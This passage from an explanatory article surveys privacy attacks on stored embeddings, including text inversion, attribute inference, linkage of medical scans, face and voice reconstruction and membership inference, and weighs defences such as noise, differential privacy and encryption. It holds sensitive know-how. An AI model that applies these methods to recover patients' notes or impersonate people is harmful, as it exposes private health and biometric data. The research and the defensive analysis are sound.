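| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

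The highest figure, 47.4%, means the attack recovered 379 of the 800 health-related instructions. Many of the other prose reconstructions were close to the original. Every prose category scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. But BERTScore does not check whether a name or number is right.

Training ran on five GPUs. For text-embedding-3-small, the guessing model took about 13 hours and the correcting model about 48. The corresponding times were about 15 and 46 hours for Mistral's encoder, and about 4 and 28 for GTR-base. Training for all three encoders used about 773 GPU-hours in total. If a GPU of this kind rents for a dollar an hour, training an attack on text-embedding-3-small costs roughly $300, plus the fees for the embeddings. After paying this once, the attacker can use the trained models on any vector from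 that encoder, no matter who owns the vector.

Elaasar and Lopes caution against reading too much into their figures. They trained each attack only once and give no margins of error. Random variation in the choice of 800 texts would alone give the 47.4% a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. They did not run the attack without the stolen vector, so they cannot tell how much the language model could have guessed without it. This matters most for the health-related instructions, many of which may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". These instructions were questions about health, not patient notes, and the study did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details were recovered. All the texts were in English.

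The figures are not an upper limit either, because the attack ran for only five rounds, without beam search. Vec2Text once recovered 92% on GTR-base, but here the rate never rose above 14.8%. The texts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap a longer search would close. The table therefore does not show that GTR-base is the safe choice.

### When the store keeps a vector for every token

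The attacks described so far start from one vector per passage. A search system that stores a vector for each token, or a hospital that sends such vectors in sequence to an outside company, exposes much more information. An attacker can infer the text's length from the number of vectors and its word order from their order. Each vector also mainly reflects a single token, whereas averaging the vectors would blend that token with all the others.

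In the extreme case, the hospital runs only the encoder's first step, which replaces each token with its starting vector from a table. Anyone who has the same table can look up the vectors in reverse and read the text without error. Later layers mix in the surrounding words, so this look-up stops working, but the tokens can remain recognisable. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kugler and colleagues recovered text in 2024 from the token vectors of BERT, a widely used text encoder.

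The internal vectors of a chatbot's language model allow an even more direct search. These models usually process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker with the model's weights can try all 30,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one whose vector matches, and then do the same for each later position. A 32-token prompt takes at most 32 × 30,000, or 960,000, attempts instead of 10¹⁴³. In principle this recovers the whole prompt exactly, provided that the vectors are unaltered and precise enough to tell the tokens apart. The weights are public for open models but not for the leading commercial ones. This method does not work on a single vector for the whole passage, because that vector depends on all the tokens at once.

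### Do embeddings reveal as much as text?

The Vec2Text paper is titled *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced its main results with small differences. They used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so they confirmed how well those models perform but did not repeat the training. One of the OpenAI models was missing, so they could not check the 60.9% figure. They also tried the attack on passwords from a real leak, such as "lamborghin1". Passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture, but the attack still recovered some of the difficult ones.

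Morris and colleagues also found that the attack works less well on longer text. With text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. But if each token had the same independent chance of being recovered correctly at both lengths, the attack would have recovered about 28% of the longer passages. It recovered far fewer, so it must also get a larger share of the individual tokens wrong in longer passages. It recovered only about half of the words in news articles cut off at 128 tokens, though these also differed from its training data.

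Reconstruction recovers the subject of a text much better than its wording. ZSinvert's word F1 stayed near 50 for passages from 16 to 128 tokens. Ondov and colleagues reconstructed longer texts, summaries of clinical trials averaging 304 tokens. When they embedded the reconstructions, the average cosine similarity to the originals was up to 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best version of Vec2Text, which worked from a different encoder's vectors. That shows a close match in topic, but an invented trial of the same drug could also score well. Published trial summaries also follow a standard form, unlike ward notes.

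A hospital's most exposed vectors are those made from short texts. Vec2Text has not reliably recovered anything as long as a 200-token paragraph about Mrs Larsen. But the questions in a semantic cache are short, and a doctor's question may contain both a patient's name and a suspected diagnosis. Engineers who split notes into shorter passages to make searches more precise also make each vector easier to invert.

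Unfamiliar material lowers the exact-match rate, but this may protect patients less than it seems. Morris and colleagues took hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented patient names, cut each note to 32 tokens, and tested Vec2Text on them. The attack recovered only 26.0% of the notes exactly but got the patient's full name right in 89.2%, so a thief would usually learn who the patient was even without an exact match. A full record would be harder to reconstruct, since these extracts were very short and all contained a name.

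When the attack gets a name wrong, the false name can look as natural as the true one, because the language model fills any gap with something plausible. In one note, the attack turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson" but correctly recovered that an infant was on a breathing tube. Anyone who acts on such a reconstruction, whether a blackmailer or a journalist, could attach a diagnosis to a person who was never in the hospital, and an investigator could warn the wrong patient.

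A thief who can run the encoder can reduce this uncertainty by putting different names into the reconstructed sentence, embedding each version and seeing which comes closest to the stolen vector. A list of patients taken from the metadata or from another breach would make this quick. The rest of the sentence may still contain mistakes, so the closest name is not proof unless the cosine similarity reaches 1. But choosing from a list of a few thousand names is far easier than spelling an unknown one, because the vector needs to retain less of the original.

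## What embeddings reveal about faces, health and group membership

A thief may be able to learn one fact about a patient, such as whether she is pregnant, without recovering the exact text of her medical note, either by predicting the fact from the note's vector or by working out which vector is hers. A thief can also use a face template to generate a picture that a recognition system accepts as the person.

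### Predicting a fact from a vector

In attribute inference, the attacker collects texts or images whose attribute is already known, embeds them with the victim's encoder, and trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the vector. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With weights of (0, 1, 1), the three toy vectors from earlier score 3 for chest pain (2, 1, 2), 4 for angina (1, 2, 2) and −3 for the car park (2, −2, −1), so a threshold of 0 separates the heart complaints from the car park. The attacker can then run the trained classifier on every stolen vector with very little computation.

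*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) shows that inferring who wrote a text from its embedding can take few labelled examples. The test used sentences from novels, and a simple classifier had only the embeddings and 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With several hundred candidate authors, it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of recognising writing style and methods based on other kinds of embedding. The measure of accuracy was generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five guesses.

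Training rewarded these encoders for giving neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences in a novel have the same author, so the vectors came to encode authorship as a side effect. Vectors of hospital notes could likewise encode the ward or disease if notes from one ward, or about one disease, tend to occur together in the training pairs.

In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang and colleagues (2024) recovered 98.84% of patients' ages, 99.47% of their sexes and 79.07% of their diseases from embedded hospital notes, without querying the victim's encoder. A standard attack in the same test recovered 94.73% of the sexes but only 7.79% of the ages. Strictly speaking, this was inversion, because software extracted the details from reconstructed text, but it shows that a reconstruction can preserve facts that matter to a patient. The result is two years old and is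 weak evidence of how well a classifier would do on vectors from current text encoders.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could predict a person's recorded sex from embeddings of their brain scans. The study used five publicly available encoders and two collections of scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and tested the classifier only on people whose scans were not in the training data. With the most revealing encoder, the classifier was right 90.9% of the time in one collection and 95.5% in the other, with both sexes weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

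Chest X-rays carry similar information. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a test on 480 X-rays in which a simple classifier predicted sex, age and race from a model's internal vectors. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience predicted the same attributes from the images, and the vectors held more of this demographic information than the radiologists could see.

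Sex and age are easy to infer because every group is large. A rare diagnosis is harder to infer reliably. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have HIV, and that a classifier correctly labels 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who do not. It flags 95 patients with HIV and 495 without it, so only about 16% of the flagged patients have HIV. A blackmailer could still use the list, which could also harm the 495 patients flagged incorrectly.

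### Finding a known person's vector

In linkage, the attacker starts with a known person. Suppose the attacker has a scan of Mrs Larsen's brain from another clinic. They embed it with the hospital's encoder and look for the nearest stored vector. If that vector comes from another scan of her brain, they can link her name to the data stored with it, perhaps a ward and a date, and to anything a classifier predicts from it.

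The name has to come from data the attacker already has. If the scan from the other clinic also has no name attached, the match shows only that both records belong to the same person. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* calls this weaker result "pseudo-reidentification".

Bajar and colleagues measured linkage by checking, for each scan, whether the nearest other scan came from the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for each encoder and the results for predicting sex.

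| Encoder | Linkage, 150 people | Linkage, 69 people | Sex, 150 people | Sex, 69 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1 | 99.4 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4 | 97.5 | 78.9 | 87.2 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5 | 97.1 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6 | 97.3 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Guessing | 0.7 | 1.4 | 50 | 50 |

None of these encoders was trained to recognise people, and DINO-ViT learned from ordinary photographs rather than medical images. AnatCL was the best encoder for finding a person but the worst for predicting sex. SAM-Med3D was the worst for finding a person but still predicted sex well, so a hospital that picks an encoder because it resists linkage may still expose other information, such as patients' sex.

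Much of the identifying information is anatomical. When Bajar and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 15 conventional measurements of each brain, they still matched 75.0% of scans in the larger group and 99.9% in the smaller one. The smaller group was an easier test because it had more scans per person, some only two weeks apart, while the follow-ups in the larger group spanned years.

### Why a million records are harder than a hundred

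In that experiment, every scan had a match among at most 150 people. Real embedding stores can be far larger and may not include the person being sought.

Suppose that a store holds 1,000,000 vectors and exactly one belongs to the person the attacker is looking for. The attacker accepts any vector above a similarity threshold, and the false-match rate, the share of other people's vectors that pass it, is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of false matches is

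999,999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10

If the true vector also passes, the attacker has about eleven candidates. Without further information, each has roughly a 9% chance of being correct. If the person was never in the store, the attacker still gets about ten matches, all of them wrong. Among 150 people, the same false-match rate would produce a false match in only about one search in 670.

An attacker can identify the right person more reliably by ranking the candidates by similarity, or by using leaked metadata to shrink the pool. If sex, ward and year of birth leave only 1,000 records, the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.01, which makes a match fairly reliable.

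Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with chest X-rays in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*. Their attacker has X-rays without names and a separate collection of written reports. To work out which report belongs to which X-ray, the attacker uses a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The attacker computes the image vectors from the X-rays, but someone who stole them could run the same comparison.

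Across eight models and three datasets, the best model ranked the right report first for only 0.40% of the X-rays, in a pool of 24,587 studies. An attacker who could discard reports with the wrong sex, age group or X-ray view typically had 327 reports left. The attacker could also answer only when confident, meaning the best report scored well ahead of the second best. Of the 100 most confident matches, 67.68% were correct. Using the three attributes without the model gave 24.99%.

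This result depends heavily on the attacker's data. Precision fell to 37.23% when the pool grew to all 123,100 studies in the dataset, and to 41.26% when 5% of the entries for each attribute were wrong. When the attacker also knew the year of the X-ray, the typical pool shrank to 24 reports and 99 of the 100 most confident matches were correct. The attacker could not tell when the right report was missing from the collection, because the gap between the best and second-best scores was no smaller in those cases.

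Rui Santos and colleagues express less concern about such risks in a March 2026 commentary, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. They argue that predicting someone's age or sex does not identify them, and that linkage is unlikely unless someone intends it and has a good deal of other data. This is reasonable for accidents in a research group but less reassuring after a theft, because the thief already has the intent, and the X-ray experiment shows how much age and sex can help an attacker who has a second collection.

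### X-rays, eyes and tissue samples

Chest X-rays can also identify people without any reports. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two X-rays show the same patient, using images of 30,805 people. It classified 95.55% of pairs correctly. If the error rate were the same for matching and non-matching pairs, comparing one X-ray with one from each of 30,000 other patients would produce more than 1,300 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches.

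General-purpose encoders are worse at re-identifying patients than a network trained for that task. In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose encoders to re-identify patients from 40.3% of retinal photographs, 46.3% of retinal cross-section scans and 25.9% of chest X-rays. With a network trained to recognise patients, the rates were 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%.

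Researchers dispute how much of the original result reflects the patients themselves. Engelmann, Wagner and others attribute the result to near-identical images in a 2026 reply cited by Bajar and colleagues. If a clinic takes two pictures of the same eye within a minute, a computer can match them by lighting and framing. That would not help a thief who has a picture from another year.

Retinal images are less dependable as identifiers than fingerprints. According to *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, their quality varies with the equipment, the technique and the patient's condition, and ageing and disease change the retina. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning* reports that pictures of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, can confirm a person's identity. But its researchers compared images in pairs instead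 of searching a whole collection, and did not test eyes that disease had substantially changed.

The risk extends to microscope images of tissue. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-identification from histopathology images* that even fairly simple networks could match these images to patients "with substantial accuracy".

The evidence is thinnest on whether a thief could reconstruct a medical image from its embedding. *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* discusses an older kind of image descriptor and notes that most reconstruction research uses everyday photographs. It is unclear, according to the paper, how well those methods would work on medical scans, which differ in texture, noise and structure. This uncertainty does not prove that a hospital's scans are safe from reconstruction, and linkage does not require reconstruction.

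### Rebuilding a face from its template

Face templates are designed to find known people, so a thief with a copied gallery and the right encoder can embed a photograph from social media and check whether the person in it is enrolled. Reconstruction does the reverse, producing a face from the template of someone the thief may never have seen.

To train a generator for this, the attacker needs faces but not the victims' faces. According to *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), public photographs or computer-generated faces will do. The attacker runs them through the target encoder, so that each picture has a known template. The generator then receives a template and produces a picture, and training adjusts it until its pictures resemble the originals. An attacker who has the encoder's internals can train directly for the property that matters most,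 by making

cos(E(G(v)), v)

as large as possible, where v is a template, G(v) is the generated picture and E(G(v)) is that picture's own template.

Early generators of this kind tended to produce blurred faces. Newer attacks use an existing image generator that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces, and train only a small adaptor that converts a template into a suitable list. The result looks like a photograph even where the adaptor has got a detail wrong, so the sharpness of the image is not evidence that the face is accurate.

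Researchers therefore judge the picture by whether a recognition system accepts it as the victim. The result depends on the system's threshold, which operators describe by its false-match rate, the share of strangers' attempts the system would accept. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier reconstruction attacks with success rates between 94% and 98% at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. Another reached 73% at 1 in 10,000. These attacks used different methods and encoders, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole drop.

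A system that guards something valuable should allow even fewer false matches. The US standards agency NIST reports face recognition accuracy at a false-match rate of 1 in a million, and most of the older results don't show how often a reconstructed face would be accepted at that rate.

Kim, Paik and colleagues tested such settings with an attack that needs no stolen template. The attacker submits 100 chosen faces to the target system, which returns a score for how closely each resembles the enrolled person. The attacker can compute templates for the chosen faces with their own encoder, so each score shows roughly how far the hidden template lies from a known point. The attacker then estimates the template from all the scores, and a generator turns the estimate into a face.

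Amazon's Rekognition service accepted 92.8% of these faces on a standard set of photographs, at the confidence threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Against freely available recognition systems set to 1 in a million, the success rate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. The attack had to estimate the template from outside. A thief who has copied the real template and can run the encoder that made it avoids the errors of that estimate, so the figures suggest that stolen templates are also a risk, although the researchers did not measure that case.

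A reconstructed face puts the victim at greater risk if other systems accept it too, because a thief could then steal a template from an office entrance and use the reconstruction at a bank. Researchers test this by checking the reconstruction with an encoder other than the one they inverted. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does so with two encoders, but at lenient cosine thresholds of about 0.11. Two templates match if the angle between them is less than about 84 degrees, while unrelated ones are usually close to 90 degrees apart. The researchers chose thresholds at which the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A bank would not set its threshold this way. The resulting success rates can't be compared with those measured at a threshold that wrongly accepts 1 stranger in a million.

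All these figures come from tests in which researchers gave the pictures to the software as files. At a real door, the thief would have to get the picture past a camera and perhaps a check that a live person is standing there. Online services that accept an uploaded photograph would be easier to get into.

### Why nobody can change a stolen face

Replacing a stolen face template protects less than changing a stolen password, because people cannot enrol a different face, at the same company or anywhere else. A company can re-embed everyone's photographs with a different encoder, so that the stolen vectors no longer match anything in its gallery. But a picture reconstructed from an old template still resembles the same face, and the new encoder may accept it just as the old one did.

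Most people's faces are already on the internet, which makes the theft of a gallery of face embeddings somewhat less harmful. A thief who wants to impersonate a well-known executive, for example, can start from a press photograph. The theft matters more for people who have kept their pictures private, and when the gallery links faces to other information. Someone with a clinic's stolen gallery and a person's photograph could find out that the person is a patient there.

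*DiffMI* (2025) notes that face embeddings are often stored unencrypted because people regard them as non-sensitive, and that many commercial services give clients embeddings or similarity scores. Protected templates help only if the operator adopted them before a theft.

### Voices

A speaker recognition system works much like a face recognition system, but uses embeddings of voices. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (2026), researchers trained a model to generate speech from such embeddings and used it to impersonate people they had no recordings of. Like the attack on Rekognition, theirs used the similarity scores the system returned. It succeeded in up to 91.65% of cases after only 50 queries.

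That is a best case, and it measures acceptance by a machine, so it does not show that a relative on the telephone would be fooled. It also does not show how well an attacker would do with a stolen voice embedding but no scores. A bank that identifies customers by voice would still be unwise to assume that the embedding is harmless, because customers cannot replace their voices any more easily than their faces.

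### Whether someone's data were in a collection

Merely revealing that a person's data belong to a certain collection can be damaging. A thief who has copied the vectors and knows the exact text of a record can check whether it is in the collection by embedding the text and looking for an identical vector. Membership inference becomes a statistical problem when the attacker can only query a model trained on the collection. That model could be an encoder or a classifier head (a small model that, for example, a hospital trained on its stored embeddings).

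Song and Raghunathan tested whether embeddings reveal which text an encoder was trained on. Training makes the vectors of neighbouring sentences similar, so pairs seen in training should be slightly more similar than unseen pairs. The researchers classed every pair above a similarity threshold as a member of the training data. They measured the attack's advantage, which is the share of true members it caught minus the share of non-members it wrongly included. For sentence pairs the advantage was below 0.1, hardly better than guessing. For whole books with unusual wording it rose to about 0.3, which could mean catching half of the true members while wrongly including a fifth of the non-members.

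Current attacks compare the model's behaviour with what one would expect in each case. The attacker trains or obtains similar models, some with the target record in their training data and some without, and notes how confident each is about that record. The test is then a ratio:

LR = P(observed confidence | record was in the data) / P(observed confidence | record was not)

Suppose that 30% of the models trained with Mrs Larsen's X-ray show the confidence that the attacker observed, compared with 5% of those trained without it. That confidence is then six times as likely if her X-ray was in the data. If the attacker previously thought there was a 10% chance that it was, the odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

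In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test on diagnostic models for seven medical datasets, training 200 models per dataset to measure each patient's risk separately. On average, the attack's success was close to guessing, but for a small group of patients it was almost always right. This group grew with model size. In a set of photographs of skin conditions, no patients were this exposed with the smallest model, but about one in ten were with the largest.

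Some groups were over-represented among the most exposed records. In data from an emergency department, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high in the most exposed 1% of records as in the data as a whole. Black patients were over-represented by 31% and people with cancer by 18%.

These attacks used the predictions of complete diagnostic models, not stored vectors. A classifier head gives the same kind of predictions but is much smaller. Larger models leaked more in these tests, so the percentages may not apply to a classifier head.

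*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership inference has a practical weakness, because the attacker must already know something about the person. An attacker who needs a patient's full record to find out whether it was in the training data may learn little that is new. But Knolle and colleagues found that some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

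The harm then depends on whose data the collection holds. Learning that someone's X-ray was among hundreds of thousands from a general hospital reveals almost nothing about their health. Knolle and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attack that shows someone's data was included also reveals that they had cancer.

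## Noise, encryption and other protections against reading embeddings

A vector store has to compare embeddings to search them, and a thief can learn from the same comparisons. Protections that keep a store searchable therefore leave some information readable, or make search slower or less accurate.

### Adding noise

The simplest protection adds a small random amount to every number in a vector before storing it. Instead of E(x), the store then holds

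E(x) + σε

where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the scale. A thief who copies the store gets only the noisy vectors.

If a vector of 768 numbers has length 1 and σ is 0.01, the noise moves it by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, which turns it by about 15 degrees. This barely affects search, because the noise has a random direction and only the part of it along the query, typically about 0.01, changes the score. The full 0.28 interferes with Vec2Text, which works by matching the whole vector.

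Morris and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack. With σ at 0.01, search quality fell by about 2% and the attack's BLEU score dropped to 13% of its former value. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections of text, but warn that a badly chosen σ can easily harm search. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) also notes that search remains effective only with minimal noise.

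In those tests, the attacker did not account for the noise. ZSinvert, the 2025 attack that needs no text-vector pairs, handles noise somewhat better, but mainly in matching the vector rather than the words. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran it on noisy vectors in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the originals but an F1 of only 15 out of 100. Such output may reveal a text's subject but little of its wording.

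Wang and colleagues' own attack, DAEI, cleans the vectors before inverting them. Normally one would train a denoiser on pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but their attacker never sees a clean one. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, gets around this. For a noisy vector y of d numbers and a denoiser h, the quantity

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

equals, on average, the squared distance between the denoised vector and the clean one. The first term grows when the denoiser moves the vector far. The second contains the divergence of h, which measures how strongly its output reacts to small changes in its input, and so grows when the denoiser lets noise through. The attacker can compute all of this from noisy vectors, provided they know σ. Embedding one text ten times is enough to estimate σ with a typical error below 1%.

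The table gives results for GTR-base with σ at 0.01 and outputs of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | Vectors | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | clean | 63 | 87 |
| Vec2Text, trained on clean vectors | noisy | 13 | 50 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy vectors | noisy | 19 | 58 |
| ZSinvert | noisy | 1 | 15 |
| DAEI | noisy | 49 | 77 |

DAEI thus recovered most of what the noise had hidden, although its denoiser at first removed only 29% of the squared error. With twice the noise, DAEI still had a BLEU score of 40. On medical exam questions, which it had not trained on, it scored 49, compared with 67 for Vec2Text on clean vectors. Wang and colleagues report no exact-match rate and did not count recovered names, so the risk to an individual patient is less clear. But their attacker could obtain only noisy vectors from the encoder. A thief who can run the hospital's encoder without the noise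 can also train on clean vectors, and should do at least as well.

Rounding has a similar effect to noise. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits instead of 32, and on one collection Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 while search quality stayed the same. They caution that an attacker could train on rounded vectors. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost Vectors* that even without such training, 8-bit vectors retained 93% of the original reconstruction score, though that score was already low. Many vector stores round to save space, and their operators should not count this as protection.

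### What differential privacy guarantees

Modest noise works only until somebody builds a better attack. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A randomised procedure M has this property if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is a chosen number, unrelated to the random ε above, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, seeing the output can multiply the odds in favour of D over D′ by at most e^ε. If a thief thinks there is a 10% chance that the input was D rather than D′, and ε is 1, the odds can rise from 1:9 to at most 2.7:9, which is a probability of about 23%. If ε is 10, the odds can grow 22,000-fold, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

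The protection that differential privacy gives depends on which inputs count as neighbours. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026), neighbours are two collections that are identical except that one contains an extra embedding. The method releases noisy sums of many embeddings, so a reader of the sums can hardly tell whether Mrs Larsen's note was included. Many records share the noise, so it distorts the results less than separate noise for each record would. But the guarantee covers only the released sums, so a thief who copies the original embeddings can still read them.

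To protect each stored vector, any two texts have to count as neighbours. The vector of Mrs Larsen's allergy paragraph must then look almost the same as that of a notice about the car park, and search depends on telling them apart. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured this conflict. They set δ to 1 in 100,000 and used a standard formula for the noise:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ / ε ≈ 4.8 / ε

where Δ is the greatest possible distance between two vectors, which they took to be 1. At an ε of 100, which guarantees nothing useful, search found only 55.8% of the ten nearest passages. At 10 it found 0.4%, and at 1 it found practically none. These figures even flatter the method, because two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart. By the same formula, the modest noise that stopped Vec2Text corresponds to an ε of about 480.

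*Transform Before You Query* (2025) also concludes that noise strong enough to resist inversion significantly reduces search accuracy. Splitting a note into passages weakens the privacy guarantee further, because the passages' ε values add up. If a hospital protects each of the six passages of Mrs Larsen's note with an ε of 1, the note as a whole has an ε of 6, which is a weaker guarantee.

### Encryption at rest

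Encryption at rest scrambles the files on a disk with a secret key. The database decrypts them as it loads them, so search is as accurate as before and usually almost as fast. A thief who steals the disk or a backup but not the key gets only random-looking data.

Encryption at rest does not protect vectors from an intruder with valid credentials, because the database decrypts them for anyone who logs in. An intruder who controls a running server can also read them, since the server's memory contains the decrypted data. The intruders at Qdrant had credentials for the machines that run customers' clusters, so encryption at rest alone would probably not have stopped them from reading the data.

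### Encryption that preserves distances

Some schemes keep vectors encrypted during search by changing all of them in the same secret way, so that similar vectors stay close together. The crudest method multiplies every vector by one secret number, which hides very little because each vector keeps its direction. If the encoder produces vectors of length 1, as many do, a thief can recover the originals by dividing each stolen vector by its length.

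A secret rotation hides more. It turns every vector the same way, so the angles between them don't change. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' test, Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on rotated vectors, about what it scored on vectors with heavy noise added. Once the researchers undid the rotation with the key, the score was 21.5. The application must rotate every new query, so the key has to be on a server, where an intruder may find it. An attacker who knows the texts behind enough of the rotated vectors can also calculate the key by least squares.

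Researchers take SAP more seriously. This scheme multiplies each vector by a secret number and adds fresh noise. In *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) found it as fast as unprotected search, although the vectors took up twice the space. But they measured its speed with the noise set to zero. Adding noise would not slow the server, but it would make the results less accurate.

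A thief who copies such a store learns roughly which records resemble each other. According to Kermarrec and colleagues, anyone who knows or guesses the encoder can then use embeddings of public text to label groups of records by topic. They say the noise also hinders inversion. DAEI's results give some reason to doubt this, because dividing a vector by its length leaves an ordinary noisy vector, although DAEI was built for a different kind of noise.

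Someone who cannot read any of the vectors can still learn from the pattern of searches. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SAGE, which needs only the identifiers of the records that each search returns. It links two records by the Jaccard index of the searches that returned them, which is the number that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one. In the paper's example with seven medical records, three searches returned record 1 or record 2, and two of those returned both, so their link is 2/3. The link between records 4 and 5 is only 1/4. The links divide the records into two groups, which might be cardiology and dermatology, but do not show which is which.

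To label the records, the attacker needs outside knowledge. With the correct labels for 1% of the records, SAGE labelled between 27.8% and 84.3% of records correctly, depending on the dataset. When the attacker knew only roughly how common each category was, SAGE labelled 66.9% correctly on a collection of news articles. It also worked on a real system with distance-preserving encryption. Because the attacker has to watch many searches, the threat is the hosting company or an intruder who stays in the system, rather than a thief who copies the store once.

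### Computing on encrypted vectors

Stronger schemes let a server calculate similarity scores without decrypting anything. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is a sum of products, and some forms of encryption let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers so that the result is correct once decrypted. The hospital keeps the key, decrypts the scores the server sends back and picks the best passages.

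Kermarrec and colleagues tested two schemes that encrypt the stored vectors in this way, EMVP and BNTM, on 8.8 million web passages. The table shows each method's speed when finding 90% of the ten nearest passages, and the amount of data transferred at a slightly higher accuracy.

| Method | Searches per second | One-time upload | Download per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.7 | none required | 80 bytes |
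| SAP, without noise | 53.4 | 54 GB | 80 bytes |
| EMVP | 12.0 | 91 GB | 126 MB |
| BNTM | 1.1 | 72 GB | 1.6 MB |

A hospital that runs a few searches per minute could tolerate any of these speeds. EMVP's download is a bigger obstacle, because 126 MB takes about a second even over a gigabit connection, and all the tests ran on one machine rather than over a network. The fourfold slowdown may also be an underestimate. Kermarrec and colleagues gave every method the same simpler index because these encrypted schemes cannot use graph-based indexes, which are often faster and increasingly common in unprotected stores.

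Both schemes still reveal to the server which groups of similar vectors a query targets. A third, Tiptoe, hides this by computing over the whole collection for every query. With only 100,000 passages, it completed 1.9 searches per second and found at most 28% of the ten nearest passages. Kermarrec and colleagues estimate that one Tiptoe search of the full collection would take 46 seconds. The security of all three schemes depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

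"Encrypted search" can protect the query but leave the stored vectors readable, so buyers should check what a system encrypts. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a billion vectors in 2.3 seconds per query and found 90% of the ten nearest, but they aimed to hide the query from the server. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the query but stores the document vectors unencrypted. Such a system keeps a doctor's question private, but a thief who copies the document vectors can read them as in any other unencrypted store.

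### Protected face templates

The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, sets out three properties for stored templates:

- Irreversibility means that nobody can use a protected template to learn about the face or the original template.
- Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases come from the same person.
- Renewability means that the operator can cancel a stolen template and make a new, independent one from the same face.

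Ordinary face templates have none of these protections. A generator can reconstruct a face from its template, and two companies using the same encoder hold nearly identical vectors for the same person.

PolyProtect, which Vedrana Krivokuća Hahn and Sébastien Marcel of the Swiss research institute Idiap proposed in 2021, aims at all three. Each person gets a secret set of multipliers and powers. The system takes the template's numbers five at a time and combines each group into one number. With groups of three, to keep the arithmetic short, a template of (2, 1, 2), multipliers of 3, −4 and 1 and powers of 2, 1 and 3 give

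3 × 2² − 4 × 1¹ + 1 × 2³ = 16

The template (0, −4, 0) also gives 16, so the result does not reveal the original. At the door, the system applies the same secrets to the new picture's vector and compares the results. After a theft, the operator issues new secrets.

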